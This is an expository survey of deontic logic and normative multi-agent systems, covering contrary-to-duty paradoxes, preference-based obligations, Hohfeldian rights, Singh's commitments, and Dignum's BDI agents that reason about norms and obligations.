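The four sentences in this story are consistent, and none follows from the others. Most readers conclude that Jones, who is staying at home, ought not to tell his neighbours to expect him.

In the standard logic, Og and O(g → t) imply Ot, so Jones ought to tell them. But ¬g and ¬g → O¬t imply O¬t, so he ought not to tell them. The logic does not allow both obligations, so the four statements are inconsistent. Since anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, a program that reasoned this way could derive any obligation.

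Writing the two conditional sentences in the same form removes the contradiction, but either way of doing this makes one of them follow from another sentence in the example. The first way is to write the sentence about not going as O(¬g → ¬t), which follows from Og. Jones goes in every ideal world, so any conditional that begins "if he does not go" is trivially true there. O(¬g → t) follows too, so the formula gives Jones no guidance. The second way is to write the sentence about going as g → Ot. This rule about telling the neighbours would then follow from the fact that Jones stayed at home (¬g), because classical logic counts a conditional as true whenever its "if" part is false.

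Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, discuss a cleverer version, in which the conditionals hold necessarily. This version is consistent and has no redundant statements, but it implies that in every ideal world Jones goes to help his neighbours without telling them, which nobody intended.

The example is a little artificial, but agents would very often face obligations with the same structure. Fines, refunds, apologies and late fees are all contrary-to-duty obligations.

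### Better and worse worlds

The trouble comes partly from dividing worlds into ideal ones and all the rest. Once Jones has decided to stay at home, no ideal world is within reach, and the logic treats the remaining worlds as equally bad. From the late 1960s Bengt Hansson and others ranked the worlds instead. One ranking that fits Chisholm's story, from best to worst, is:

1. Jones goes and tells them.
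2. Jones goes and does not tell them.
3. Jones does not go and does not tell them.
4. Jones does not go and tells them.

A conditional obligation O(q | p) means "q ought to be the case, given p". It is true if q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. All three of Chisholm's norms are true in this ranking. Jones goes in the best world overall. He tells them in the best world where he goes, and he does not tell them in the best world where he does not go. O(t | g) and O(¬t | ¬g) do not contradict each other because they have different conditions.

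Leendert van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan refined this approach in prohairetic deontic logic, which takes its name from a Greek word for choice. (Dignum later extended it to obligations that come from several sources.) In *Prohairetic Deontic Logic and Qualitative Decision Theory*, the obligation to do α if β is done has to meet two conditions:

- No world with β but without α is preferred to a world with both.
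- The most preferred worlds with β are worlds with α.

Hansson's approach needs only the condition about the best worlds. Under the other condition, the agent also compares worlds lower in the ranking. This condition is stated negatively because a positive version would be too strong. Suppose an agent ought to return a book and ought to pay the rent. If every world with the book returned had to be better than every world without it, then returning the book without paying the rent would be better than paying the rent without returning the book. Applying the same rule to the rent would give the opposite ranking. Van der Torre and Tan require only that a world that violates an obligation is never preferred to one that fulfils it. The two obligations can then both hold if the agent has no preference between only returning the book and only paying the rent.

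Their definition also blocks the inference that caused the contradiction. Jones ought both to go and to tell them, since no world is better than the one in which he does both. It does not follow that he ought to tell them, because the world where he goes without telling them is better than the one where he tells them and stays at home. In the letter example, "mail it or burn it" also fails the test, since leaving the letter on the desk is presumably better than burning it.

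Van der Torre and Tan tried another solution in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic* (2000), where using one inference rule early in a proof can block another rule later. Their logic handles some of the same examples, but the ranking is easier to relate to an agent choosing between outcomes.

Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that a ranking represents Chisholm's norms well but is of little use for reasoning about the fact that Jones does not go. Jones has a duty not to tell his neighbours if he stays at home, and he does stay at home, yet no unconditional duty follows. A program could add a rule that the duty applies whenever its condition is true. But this rule causes trouble in an example Forrester published in 1984, in which nobody should kill, but anyone who does kill should do it gently. Under the rule, a person who is going to kill someone tomorrow has a duty to do so gently, even though they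 could still decide not to kill anyone. Many logicians therefore apply the duty only when the condition is settled and the agent can no longer change it, which means the agent needs some record of what it can still change.

Violations also tend to be hard to express. Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, observe that many traditional logics of conditional obligation cannot express that α is obligatory when α is false. The definition with two conditions has the same problem, because the best worlds where α is false cannot be worlds where α is true. An agent therefore has to record a broken promise by some other means.

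A ranking of worlds contains no actions. People prefer sunshine to rain, but nobody is obliged to make the sun shine. A pupil might rank "good grade, no homework" above everything else, but the ranking does not show that homework causes good grades.

### What went wrong, and what to do now

Van der Torre and Tan's 1999 article, *Diagnosis and decision making in normative reasoning*, separates two tasks that people often combine when they talk about following rules. Diagnosis uses incomplete knowledge of the past to sort events into violations and non-violations. Decision making is about the future, and starts from the choices an agent still has to sort its goals into those it will fulfil and those it won't.

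Suppose a warehouse has to hand over a parcel by nine, and a courier who receives it on time has to deliver it by noon. These obligations are easy to write down, but they don't show who is at fault if the parcel hasn't arrived by one o'clock. Either the warehouse or the courier may have been late. Van der Torre and Tan's framework grew out of Raymond Reiter's theory of diagnosis, which looks for the smallest sets of faults that would explain the observations. Here there are two such sets, with one violation each. The agent needs more evidence to choose between them and has no reason yet to blame both parties.

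The agent also has to decide what to do at one o'clock, when it can no longer make the parcel arrive by noon. Van der Torre's thesis, *Reasoning about Obligations* (1997), described this situation as one where the obligation is still in force but no longer a cue for action. The agent should stop aiming for the ideal state and look for the best state it can still reach. For that it needs information that the norms don't contain: whether a second courier is free, what the courier would cost and how likely they are to find the address.

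The same point holds before anything has gone wrong. John Horty describes an agent with five dollars that can refuse a bet and keep the money, or accept it and end up with either ten dollars or nothing. If worlds with more money are better, the agent accepts the bet in the best world, so in the standard logic it ought to be the case that the agent gambles. But in that world the agent also wins, and it cannot choose whether it wins. At even odds the two actions have the same expected value, and a risk constraint might exclude the bet.

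*The role of diagnosis and decision theory in normative reasoning* (van der Torre, Ramos and colleagues, 1997) distinguishes reasoning about norms, which deontic logic formalises, from reasoning with norms, which diagnosis and decision theory formalise. The 1999 article accordingly adds methods for both diagnosis and decision making to prohairetic deontic logic instead of relying on obligations alone. An auditing program and a trading program can therefore share a set of norms, but they will need different procedures for using it.

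### Duties to someone

The formula Op doesn't name the person who has to bring about p or the person who can complain if it doesn't happen. Lawyers rarely leave this out. In articles of 1913 and 1917 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld sorted legal relations into pairs, so that whatever one party has, the other party has its counterpart:

| One party | The other party | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | The seller can demand 500 euros, and the shopping agent has to pay. |
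| Privilege | No claim | The agent may read other advertisements, and the seller cannot demand that it stop. |
| Power | Liability | The seller can accept the agent's offer and so bind the agent to it. |
| Immunity | Disability | The agent is safe from a higher price after the sale, because the seller cannot change it. |

Power and immunity are about changing the other relations. A trading agent needs to represent them because making an offer gives someone else the power to put the agent in debt.

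Christen Krogh and Henning Herrestad brought these ideas to agents. *Hohfeld in cyberspace and other applications of normative reasoning in agent technology* draws its examples from electronic commerce and from software that helps people work together. In a 1995 article, they had split a directed obligation into two parts. If i owes it to j to do A, then i is obliged to do A, and it is preferable from j's point of view that i does A. In 1996 they distinguished the person who has the obligation from the person who acts. A seller can be obliged to get a laptop to a customer even if someone else delivers it.

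Singh objected to putting the creditor's preference in the definition. Creditors usually do want what they are owed, and one who doesn't can release the debtor. Singh considered this a fact about how people use obligations, not part of what an obligation is. He compared the requirement to a rule that a statement can be true only if somebody believes it is false. Facts that everyone accepts are still true, even if they may not be worth mentioning. His approach is simpler to program because it doesn't require modeling the creditor's wishes to find out whether a debt exists.

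Singh makes a similar objection to Castelfranchi, who required both debtor and creditor to know that the creditor wants the thing promised. Singh imagines offering a student a research assistantship by letter. He is committed as soon as he mails it, before the student has heard of the offer, and anyone who finds the letter can prove the commitment.

Singh writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p), meaning that x owes p to y within the group G, and expresses Hohfeld's relations without new primitives. A claim is the same commitment seen from the creditor's side. A privilege is the absence of a claim to the contrary. In Singh's definition, x has a power over y if G is committed to carrying out x's request to change what y owes or is owed. An immunity is the absence of such a power. The marketplace must therefore back every power its members have. Sileno, Boer and van Engers reached a compatible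 conclusion by modelling a simple sale, in which Hohfeld's relations depended on a collective that both parties believe they belong to.

Commitments can also be about other commitments. If an agent promises to accept every request from members of its group, each request creates an ordinary commitment. Singh calls the promise a metacommitment and identifies the norms of a society with its metacommitments. A personal habit of accepting requests produces the same commitments, but it is not a norm, because the agent has not committed to anyone to keep it.

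Markovich (2019), in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights*, considered the formalisation of Hohfeld's work still unresolved in various ways after a century. Dong, van der Torre and Yu (2025), in *Contrary-to-Duty Rights*, revisited Chisholm's problem from the perspective of the person owed the duty. In one of their schemes, if a duty goes unfulfilled and no exception applies, that person automatically gains a claim to a remedy.

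### Seven positions

Kanger and the Swedish philosopher Lars Lindahl worked out a more systematic catalogue in the 1960s and 1970s, originally for jurisprudence and political science. It combines "shall" and "may" with an operator Do(x, q), which means that x sees to it that q. Jan Odelstad and Boman used the catalogue for robots in *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation*.

With regard to any q, an agent can do one of three things: bring about q, bring about the opposite, or stay passive. Each of these may be permitted or not, which makes eight combinations. The logic excludes the one in which nothing is permitted, because an agent cannot avoid all three. The other seven are the agent's possible normative positions. If q is "the file is public", they are:

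| May make it public | May stay passive | May keep it private | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Free to do anything |
| yes | yes | no | May publish, may not block |
| yes | no | yes | Has to decide one way or the other |
| no | yes | yes | May block, may not publish |
| yes | no | no | Has to publish |
| no | yes | no | Has to stay out of it |
| no | no | yes | Has to block |

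On its own, standard deontic logic can only classify a proposition q as obligatory, forbidden or optional. It has no simple way to distinguish an agent that must stay out of a decision from one that must make it, which is a considerable difference for a file server.

Odelstad and Boman write a norm as a pair. One part, the ground, describes a situation, and the other, the consequence, gives a normative position. The rule that a waste-collecting robot may not suddenly crowd its neighbour becomes:

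Lap₀(x, y) → ¬May Do(x, Lap₂(x, y) ∨ Lap₃(x, y))

Here Lapₙ(x, y) means that the protected zones of x and y overlap in n squares, and ∨ means "or".

Writing the norms this way also makes them easier to check, and two of the eight turn out to conflict. When two zones overlap in one or two squares, one norm permits the robot to bring about an overlap of any size, but another forbids an overlap of nine, which would put both robots on the same square. The conflict does no harm on the grid, because no single move leads from an overlap of one or two squares to an overlap of nine. It also doesn't affect the robots' filter, since only a prohibition can exclude a move. But a program that drew every classical consequence from the norms would derive a contradiction as soon as two robots came that close.

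### One contract, written twice

Suppose the shopping agent b has paid for its laptop. The seller s promises to deliver it by Friday, and to refund 50 euros if it is late. Let d stand for "the laptop has arrived by Friday" and r for "b has received a refund of 50 euros".

In standard deontic logic, the contract is written as Od (the seller ought to deliver by Friday) and ¬d → Or (if the seller doesn't, they ought to pay a refund). If Friday passes without a delivery, Or correctly follows. But Od is still true, and the logic always combines two obligations, so O(d ∧ r) follows as well, which means the seller ought to deliver on time and also pay a refund for being late. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot call this kind of result the pragmatic oddity. Van der Torre takes it as evidence that contrary-to-duty reasoning needs a ranking and can't be handled just by removing obligations when they clash.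 With conditional obligations, the contract becomes O(d) and O(r | ¬d). These rank punctual delivery best, late delivery with a refund second, and late delivery without a refund worst, without implying that the seller ought to both deliver on time and pay a refund.

For Singh, the delivery is a commitment within the marketplace M:

c₁ = C(s, b, M, d)

The refund clause is a metacommitment:

c₂ = C(s, b, M, ¬d ⇒ create(s, C(s, b, M, r)))

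The seller owes it to the buyer that, if the laptop is late, the seller will take on a new commitment to pay 50 euros. The two versions look similar until something happens to the contract:

| Event | Conditional obligations | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| The laptop arrives on Thursday. | d is true, and O(d) stays in the list. | The seller discharges c₁. |
| The buyer no longer wants it. | No formula changes until someone deletes O(d). | The buyer or the marketplace releases the seller. |
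| Another dealer takes over the order. | O(d) does not name anyone, so it stays as it was. | The new dealer or the marketplace delegates c₁, and the dealer becomes the debtor. |
| The buyer resells the right to the laptop. | O(d) stays as it was. | The buyer, if authorised, assigns c₁ to a new creditor. |
| The seller backs out on Wednesday. | The seller is heading for a violation. | The seller cancels c₁, if the marketplace's policy allows it. |
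| Friday passes without a delivery. | O(r \| ¬d) applies, since ¬d is now settled. | Under c₂ the seller creates a commitment to pay 50 euros. |

Singh's version is closer to what a trading program has to track. Its rules about who may perform each operation are especially useful. For example, they prevent the seller from getting rid of an obligation just by announcing that another dealer now has it.

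The obligations are better for checking the contract before anyone signs it. If a drafter added a clause that forbids refunds for late deliveries, a program could prove that O(r | ¬d) and O(¬r | ¬d) cannot both be true, because the best worlds with a late delivery cannot both include and exclude a refund. Singh's notation, which lacks a formal semantics, has no comparable test, although a programmer could build one by translating the conditions into a logic with a formal semantics. With either version, the program also needs a clock to tell when Friday has passed.

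Suppose it is Thursday evening and the only courier who can still meet the deadline charges 80 euros, while a late delivery costs the seller 50. The ranking puts punctual delivery first, and c₁ is still open, but the seller's program also has a reason to deliver late, since that would save 30 euros.

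## How did Dignum bring norms into an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions?

Neither way of writing the delivery contract determines what the seller's program will intend to do. From 1996 onwards, Frank Dignum worked on how agents get from norms to intentions, using the BDI loop, in which an agent updates its beliefs, considers its options and forms intentions. Boman's module discards forbidden options before comparing the rest, whereas Dignum's agents keep them, along with a record of the norms, and decide in each case whether to comply.

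### Private rules, contracts and conventions

Dignum's Kyoto paper, *Autonomous agents and social norms*, divides norms into three levels, and Dignum (1999), in *Autonomous agents with norms*, kept the division. The shopping agent could have norms at each level:

- **Private:** a rule the agent applies to itself, such as comparing three sellers before it buys anything.
- **Contract:** what one agent owes another, such as the 500 euros for the first seller.
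- **Convention:** a standard of the whole community, such as answering every offer within a day, even if no contract mentions it.

The levels differ in who can change a norm. The shopping agent can drop its private rule without telling anyone, but it needs the seller's consent to change the price. Two traders cannot abolish a convention by agreeing to ignore it, but it may fade if enough traders ignore it.

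An earlier design for business software separated the first two levels. In *Interoperable Transactions in Business Models* (1996), Weigand, Verharen and Dignum distinguish an agent's tasks, which concern only that agent, from its contracts, which cover its dealings with one other agent.

### How messages create duties

Dignum used speech act theory to explain where some of these norms come from. A speech act is something a person does by saying something. Someone who says "I promise to pay you on Friday" has made a promise and owes the money from then on.

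A promise creates a duty for the speaker, while a request is supposed to create one for the listener. Weigand and colleagues make the effect of a request depend on authorisation, so that agents cannot impose duties on others just by asking. If the speaker has the right authority, the listener is obliged to do what was asked. Without that authority, the listener has to agree first.

They describe a purchase as a series of such steps:

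1. The supplier quotes a price. The customer now has the authority to order at that price.
2. The customer places the order. The supplier now has an obligation to deliver.
3. The supplier delivers. It now has the authority to request payment.
4. The supplier requests payment. The customer now has an obligation to pay.
5. The customer pays. The supplier loses its authority to ask for the money again.

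In a shortened form of their notation, the first step is:

[quote] Aut(i, DIR(i, j, deliver))

The action in square brackets comes first, and the rest is true afterwards. Once supplier j has quoted customer i a price for some goods, i has the authority (Aut) to direct (DIR) j to deliver them. This authority resembles Hohfeld's power, since the customer can use it to change what the supplier owes. Other contracts may order the steps differently, for example by requiring payment before delivery.

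The approach was partly a response to a problem in database research. Suppose a traveller's software has reserved a flight and the airline cancels it. Database systems commonly treated a cancellation like this as a failure and went back to a point where they could try something else. Weigand and colleagues treated many such failures as violations of an obligation, so the software could also work out what the other party now owed.

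Their agents therefore have two components that respond when a supplier cancels an order. The task manager looks for another supplier and cancels anything that depended on the order, such as a shipping reservation. The contract manager deals with the original supplier and may collect a fine. The contract can remain open even after both sides have met their obligations, because a dissatisfied customer may still have the authority to make a claim. The contract ends when that authority expires.

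Houben and Dignum (1997), in *Integrating Information for Organized Work*, explain that in agents of this kind, requests and orders from other agents form contracts, which are the basis for the tasks an agent puts on its agenda. *Implementation of a cooperative agent architecture based on the language-action perspective* (1997) describes a working version of such an agent. Dignum and van Linder (1997), in *Modelling social agents*, add a social component, covering speech acts and relations between agents, to a formal theory of agents that already had components for information, action and motivation.

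An agenda based on contracts explains how an agent comes to have a task, but not how it decides against one. In a 2000 paper, Dignum and three researchers in Melbourne turned his earlier outline of a BDI architecture with norms into a loop.

### Starting work at nine

In *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, Dignum, Morley and colleagues (2000) give two reasons for storing norms as explicit statements instead of building them into the program. A norm can become obsolete when circumstances change. Agents also meet agents from other systems with different norms, and an agent with built-in norms would be slow to adjust.

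The paper separates norms from obligations, although many earlier researchers counted an obligation as one kind of norm. Its example is an office where everyone starts work at nine.

The staff may arrive at nine only because most of them take their children to school first. The starting time is then just a fact about the office, and it may well change during the school holidays. Arriving at nine is a norm if the staff regard it as the standard. They then have a reason to do it even when the schools are closed, and the group benefits because meetings are easier to plan.

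Nobody directly punishes a person who ignores the norm, but someone who always arrives at ten slowly becomes an outsider, and colleagues may stop considering their wishes when arranging meetings. If many people start coming in at eight because they cannot finish their work otherwise, the norm will change.

The nine o'clock start is an obligation if the organisation makes it a rule of conduct and sets a punishment for breaking it. In the paper's example, an employee who is late more than three times without a good reason loses at least an hour's pay that week. An employee may obey the rule to avoid the punishment, but Dignum and colleagues point out that decent societies also seem to have a norm of fulfilling one's obligations.

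The distinction matters to a programmer because the consequences of breaking a norm are harder to calculate. An agent can look up the punishment for violating an obligation, but to work out what would happen if it ignored a norm, it would have to predict how a whole group will treat it over months or years.

Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* (2002), distinguish norms from obligations slightly differently. Norms are stable and abstract and come with membership of a group, while an obligation usually results from something the agent has chosen to do, such as ordering a book. The office rule is hard to classify on this account because it has a set punishment, like an obligation, but applies to every member of the organisation, like a norm. Dignum and colleagues concede that their distinctions are fairly crude and that norms and obligations stand for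 a spectrum of outside influences.

### Two rankings of the same worlds

Both papers write norms and obligations in an extended version of van der Torre and Tan's prohairetic deontic logic. With the superscripts and subscripts moved onto one line, the notation is:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N(x: p \| q) | It is a norm of society x that p should be true when q is true. |
| O(a, b, x: p \| q) | When q is true, agent a has an obligation to agent b to make p true, and society x is responsible for enforcing the penalty. |

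The second formula resembles Singh's commitments, which also name a debtor, a creditor and a group. But the penalty is central to the formula, and Singh does not define a commitment by its penalty.

As in the original logic, the formulas get their meaning from a ranking of possible worlds. The ranking for norms places worlds with greater social worth higher, where SW(w, x) measures how good the world w is for the society x. The ranking for obligations places worlds with less punishment higher, where PW(w, a, b, x) measures how heavily a is punished in world w for failing to do what it owes b.

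Some invented figures for a single working day at the office show how the definitions work:

| | Employee arrives at nine | Employee arrives at ten |
|---|---|---|
| Social worth | 10 | 6 |
| Punishment if nine o'clock is only a norm | 0 | 0 |
| Punishment if it is also a rule of conduct | 0 | One hour's pay |

The employee arrives at nine in the world with the highest social worth, so the formula for the norm is true. Without a rule of conduct, the two worlds rank equally by punishment. Both then count as best worlds, and the employee arrives at ten in one of them, so there is no obligation to arrive at nine. A rule of conduct that docks latecomers an hour's pay creates the obligation by making the world where the employee arrives at nine rank higher.

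This definition gives an odd result in the paper's own example, where only people who are late more than three times have their pay cut. If the agent ranks single days, the first late arrival brings no pay cut, so it does not violate an obligation. A designer could avoid this by ranking longer periods. But the definition still rules out obligations that an agent can violate without any penalty, and many people would say such obligations exist.

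Each society has its own ranking for norms, and each combination of debtor, creditor and society has its own ranking for obligations. Dignum and colleagues use these separate rankings to decide which conflicts the logic allows. Obligations from the same source must be consistent, because a single ranking cannot rank both worlds where p is true and worlds where p is false highest. An agent therefore cannot have obligations to Bill to make p both true and false, but it can have an obligation to Bill to make p true and one to Chris to make p false, since these belong to different rankings.

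Allowing conflicts between sources is a clear improvement on the standard logic, which rules out all conflicting obligations. But requiring each source to be consistent seems optimistic, since one manager will sometimes give two contradictory instructions. An agent that recorded both would have contradictory beliefs. To avoid this, it would have to notice the conflict before recording them and ask which instruction to follow.

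An example in the 2002 article shows how easily an agent can take on more obligations than it can fulfil. A shopping agent looking for a book has bid 35 dollars in an eBay auction and promised a broker called El Cheapo to buy the book if the broker finds it for less than 30. Its user then needs the book by Monday, so the agent orders a copy from Amazon for 40 dollars. Moments later it wins the auction, and before it can withdraw its request to the broker, El Cheapo reports a copy for 28. The agent now has three obligations, each of which made sense when the agent accepted it, but its user can spend only 50 dollars. The logic can represent this without a contradiction because the obligations have different creditors.

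### From a condition to an intention

Dignum and colleagues store norms and obligations as a form of belief because an agent's information about them may be incomplete or wrong. They add steps to the standard BDI loop to connect these beliefs to action.

In the standard version, an agent has a queue of events that require a response. An event may come from outside, from a change in the agent's beliefs, or from a plan that has set a subgoal. The agent also has a library of plans, each of which specifies the event that triggers it, the conditions under which the agent can use it, and the steps to carry out.

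The main addition is the deontic event, an internal signal that a norm or obligation has just become applicable. Suppose a library asks borrowers to return a book within two days if another reader requests it. The process for an agent that manages someone's loans would be:

1. The agent believes that it has this conditional obligation to the library. Nothing happens yet.
2. The library reports that another reader wants the book. The agent updates its beliefs, and the condition is now true.
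3. The loop posts a deontic event on the queue: the agent has an obligation to return the book.
4. The agent looks for plans that this event triggers. One of them is to arrange for a courier to take the book back.
5. The agent compares this plan with its other options.
6. If it chooses the plan, the plan becomes an intention, and the agent starts to carry it out.

A programmer could produce the same behaviour in an ordinary BDI agent by writing a plan to return the book when another reader requests it. But the agent would have no record that it is obliged to return the book, or that it owes this to the library. A deontic event separates the duty from the response, so a programmer can change one without rewriting the other.

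An agent can respond to a norm without obeying it. Dignum and colleagues mention an unscrupulous agent that reacts to a burdensome obligation by leaving the country. More ordinary agents may have good reasons not to follow a norm. For example, an academic department may have a norm of attending the weekly seminar, but one of its members may have an obligation to make a telephone call at the same time. Dignum and colleagues therefore reject a simple filter on the agent's goals, which would make the agent follow every norm it could. They wanted the agent to decide whether to comply and to have reasons for its decision.

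The modified loop differs from the standard one in four places:

| Step | Standard loop | Modified loop |
|---|---|---|
| Select events | The agent takes events from the queue, often one at a time. | The queue also contains deontic events, and the agent may take several that bear on one another. |
| Add potential events | There is no such step. | The agent adds duties that would arise from the choices it is considering. |
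| Generate options | The agent lists the plans that respond to the selected event and that it can use at present. | The agent lists sets of plans that it could adopt together. |
| Deliberate | The agent chooses with a fixed strategy or with plans for choosing between plans. | The agent chooses between the sets, using its ordering of norms and obligations. |
| Update intentions and act | The agent adopts the chosen plans, carries out the next step, collects new events, and drops attitudes that are fulfilled or impossible. | No change. |

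### Al's two requests

In the paper's worked example, an agent called Al gathers information for others in an organisation. Al has agreed to provide services to Bob, its boss, and to Chris, a co-worker. The organisation ranks obligations to a boss above obligations to a co-worker.

Suppose Bob needs sales figures from Al and Chris needs a list of patents. The paper uses letters for these two tasks. Both requests become due at the same moment, and Al has time for only one. The loop posts two deontic events, and Al has a plan for each.

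If Al selects one event at a time, it starts with Bob's request because of its ordering of obligations. It deals with Chris's request in the next cycle and only then discovers that it cannot do both. If Al selects both events together, it can see the conflict before it decides. The option generator then lists three possibilities: getting Bob's figures, getting Chris's list, and doing nothing. Dignum and colleagues call an agent socially responsible if it respects the organisation's ordering, and such an agent chooses to get Bob's figures.

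A simple rule about bosses would give the same result in this example. The advantage of looking at both events is clearer when Al must also consider what to tell the person it disappoints.

### Norms about what the agent intends

Some norms apply to an agent's intentions as well as its actions. If Al does not intend to do what it owes Bob, it should tell him. Jennings had wanted teams to have conventions of this kind. Dignum and colleagues call them introspective norms. Al's can be written as:

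N(x: told(b) | O(a, b, x: p) ∧ ¬I(p))

Here a is Al, b is Bob, and I(p) means that Al intends to make p true. The norm applies when Al has the obligation but not the intention. The agent therefore needs a way to refer to its own intentions when it represents norms, and any language that agents use to tell one another about norms must also be able to express intentions.

These norms also make planning harder. Al has no duty to tell Bob anything until it decides not to do the task, so the standard loop has no event to process before then. By the time the event appears, Al has already made the decision that the norm should have influenced.

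The paper describes a case where the task is trivial but failing to warn Bob is serious, because he would come to see Al as unreliable. Suppose the effort of doing the task is a loss of 2 units for Al, while the direct consequences of not doing it are a loss of only 1. Al decides not to do it. In the next cycle, the norm about telling Bob becomes applicable, but the message system is down. Bob hears nothing and loses confidence in Al, which adds a loss of 10. Al can now either accept a total loss of 11 or try to reverse its decision, whereas doing the task in the first place would have meant a loss of 2.

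Dignum and colleagues solve this with potential deontic events. Before generating its options, the agent works out which duties would arise if it chose not to fulfil its current obligations, and adds them to the events it is considering. It repeats this step because one such duty can lead to another. Al can then compare 2 with 11 while it still has a choice.

With the introspective norm added, the conflict between Bob and Chris produces eight options instead of three:

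| Task Al carries out | Who Al could tell |
|---|---|
| Bob's figures | Chris, or nobody |
| Chris's list | Bob, or nobody |
| Neither | Both, only Bob, only Chris, or nobody |

A socially responsible Al gets Bob's figures and tells Chris that the list will not come. A simpler agent might choose the same task but leave Chris waiting.

The example changes again if the organisation also expects its members not to let down colleagues under severe personal stress. If Chris is under such stress, this norm supports doing Chris's task first. The organisation's ordering does not rank this norm against the obligation to Bob, so Al may choose either task, as long as it informs the other person. Two agents with the same information could therefore decide differently without either being irresponsible. The authors regard such differences as part of an agent's "personality".

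The number of options could become a problem. If Al can meet only one request, it has 112 combinations of tasks and messages to choose from when it receives five requests, and 6,144 when it receives ten. Most of these are obviously poor, such as doing nothing and telling nobody, so a practical version of the loop would need to discard them early.

### Where goals come in

The loop in the 2000 paper responds to duties imposed from outside. For simplicity, the paper left out the agent's own desires and suggested adding them later in much the same way as duties, with their own events and ranking. The 2002 article took up this suggestion and described two stages of decision making.

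In the first stage, the agent weighs its desires, obligations and norms, and turns some of them into goals. In the second, it works out how to achieve those goals and forms intentions. The agent would therefore weigh a duty to return a book against its other motives before looking for a courier.

This required a distinction between desires and goals that many formal theories of BDI agents had neglected. Desires may be impossible or inconsistent with one another, but an agent's goals should be achievable together. Desires and intentions can also differ. A person may want to insult the boss but never intend to, or intend to finish a paper at the weekend while wishing not to work at all. The second case is hard to explain in a theory where every intention comes from a desire. In the 2002 model, the intention can come from an obligation or a norm.

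The article describes norms as the desires of a society, and obligations as a way to balance the desires of individuals. It also allows norms about goals:

N(x: G(p) | O(a, b, x: p))

G(p) means that the agent has p as a goal, so under the formula a member of x should adopt as a goal whatever it is obliged to bring about. This makes precise the earlier remark that decent societies have a norm of fulfilling obligations. An agent can know this norm and still fail to adopt the goal.

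An agent that is strongly committed to its existing goals will replace one only if the alternative is much better. A new duty may therefore have less effect on an agent in the middle of a plan than on one with nothing to do. The article leaves the strength of this commitment to the designer.

### What the design left out

The 2000 paper argues for explicit norms partly because norms change, but it assumes that all norms and obligations are fixed in advance, so its agents cannot learn about such changes. An office agent built to this design could represent the nine o'clock norm, but it would have no procedure for noticing that everyone now arrives at eight.

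They also do not cover cases where following a norm would not serve its purpose. If all the agent's colleagues are away, arriving at nine does not make any meeting easier to plan. A sensible person would see this, but the loop has no step for checking what a norm is meant to achieve.

Dignum and colleagues offer orderings for resolving conflicts, but say these are not a complete solution. The orderings work well when an organisation has ranked the duties, as it has for Bob and Chris. They help less when the duties come from different parts of life. If Al owed Chris something as a family member, no organisation could rank that duty against one to the boss. The 2002 article returned to the problem with some simple rules, which its authors called "over simplistic".

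The paper presents the modified loop as a dozen lines of pseudocode, without an implementation or an experiment. It lists simulations of agents with different personalities as future work. The business agents of 1997 had a working implementation, but that is not evidence that deontic events would work in a large system or that an agent could process them quickly enough.

The relation between Dignum's levels also remained unsettled. Two decades later, Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020) observed in *Social rules for agent systems* that most papers dealt with norms, conventions or social practices one at a time, and that hardly any research examined how they were related.

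The largest omission is norm adoption. Dignum and colleagues recognise that a norm may apply to an agent that has not adopted it, but they set that case aside. Al's norms are already in place when the example begins, and the paper does not explain why an agent with its own goals would have adopted them.

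## Why would a self-interested agent accept a norm?

Dignum had worked on this problem with Conte and Castelfranchi two years before the paper about Al. Their *Autonomous Norm Acceptance* (1998) tried to explain how a norm can influence an agent that acts only for its own goals. They called such an agent self-interested. It need not be selfish, since one of its goals may be that someone else does well, but it takes on a new goal only if it believes the new goal serves one it already has.

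The agent first has to believe that the norm exists and applies to it. It may then adopt the norm as a goal (norm acceptance). It decides whether to act as the norm requires (norm compliance) only after accepting the norm. An agent may therefore know of a norm it has not accepted, or accept a norm and then fail to follow it.

Castelfranchi (2013) explains in *Cognitivizing "Norms". Norm Internalization and Processing* why the goal in the middle matters. A filter like Boman's can only remove options, but people also use norms to get others to do things they would not have thought of, such as telling a buyer about a weak battery.

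### Four abilities

The 1998 paper describes a norm-autonomous agent by what it can do. Such an agent can:

1. recognise a norm as a norm, and so form the belief that it exists;
2. work out whether the norm concerns it, and decide whether to accept it;
3. decide whether to comply with the norm or violate it;
4. take the initiative in passing the norm on, by prescribing it to other agents, watching what they do, and judging or punishing them.

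A robot under Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws has none of these abilities, and Al has little more than the third.

*From Social Monitoring to Normative Influence* (Conte and Dignum, 2001) developed the fourth ability. An agent that recognises a norm can use it to judge others even if the norm doesn't apply to the agent itself, as when a pedestrian checks whether drivers obey the traffic rules. But an atheist has no business checking whether a Catholic goes to church, though the atheist can object if the Catholic breaks a rule of tolerance that holds for both of them. The critic need not obey the norm. Conte and Dignum remark that people who complain about bad drivers when they are on foot often drive the same way.

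Castelfranchi attributes this interest in other people's conduct to the form of the goal. The agent believes that the norm's issuer wants every member of some class to do A. If the agent adopts that goal in full, it wants both itself and the other members to do A. When one of them doesn't, the agent is disappointed as well as surprised.

### Telling a norm from a demand

An agent on an open network will receive many messages that contain the word "must". A rival could send "sellers must not charge less than 400 euros". In the 1998 paper, the agent therefore treats an incoming prescription as a candidate norm and applies several tests to it.

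The agent first checks whether the candidate norm follows from one it already recognises. For example, if it recognises a norm that sellers must describe their goods honestly, it can recognise a rule about disclosing defects without further inquiry, because the rule is an application of that norm.

If a candidate norm is new, the agent checks whether the issuer is entitled to issue norms to these agents, on this subject and in this context. The operator of a marketplace can make rules for sales there, but it has no authority over what the same sellers do elsewhere. People judge whether an issuer is entitled by signals such as uniforms and official documents. Castelfranchi argues that these signals show that the issuer is not speaking in its own name and is addressing someone as a member of a class. A trading program would need some equivalent, such as a digital signature from the operator.

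The agent then considers the issuer's motives. Someone with the right authority may use it for private ends, like a traffic officer who clears a parking space for a friend. If the agent believes the issuer is only pursuing a private interest, it treats the message as a personal demand rather than a norm.

These tests need a starting point. An agent can't judge whether the operator is entitled to make rules unless it already recognises a norm about who may make them, and it can't trace that norm back to earlier ones forever. In practice, the designer has to supply the first norms or name the first authority.

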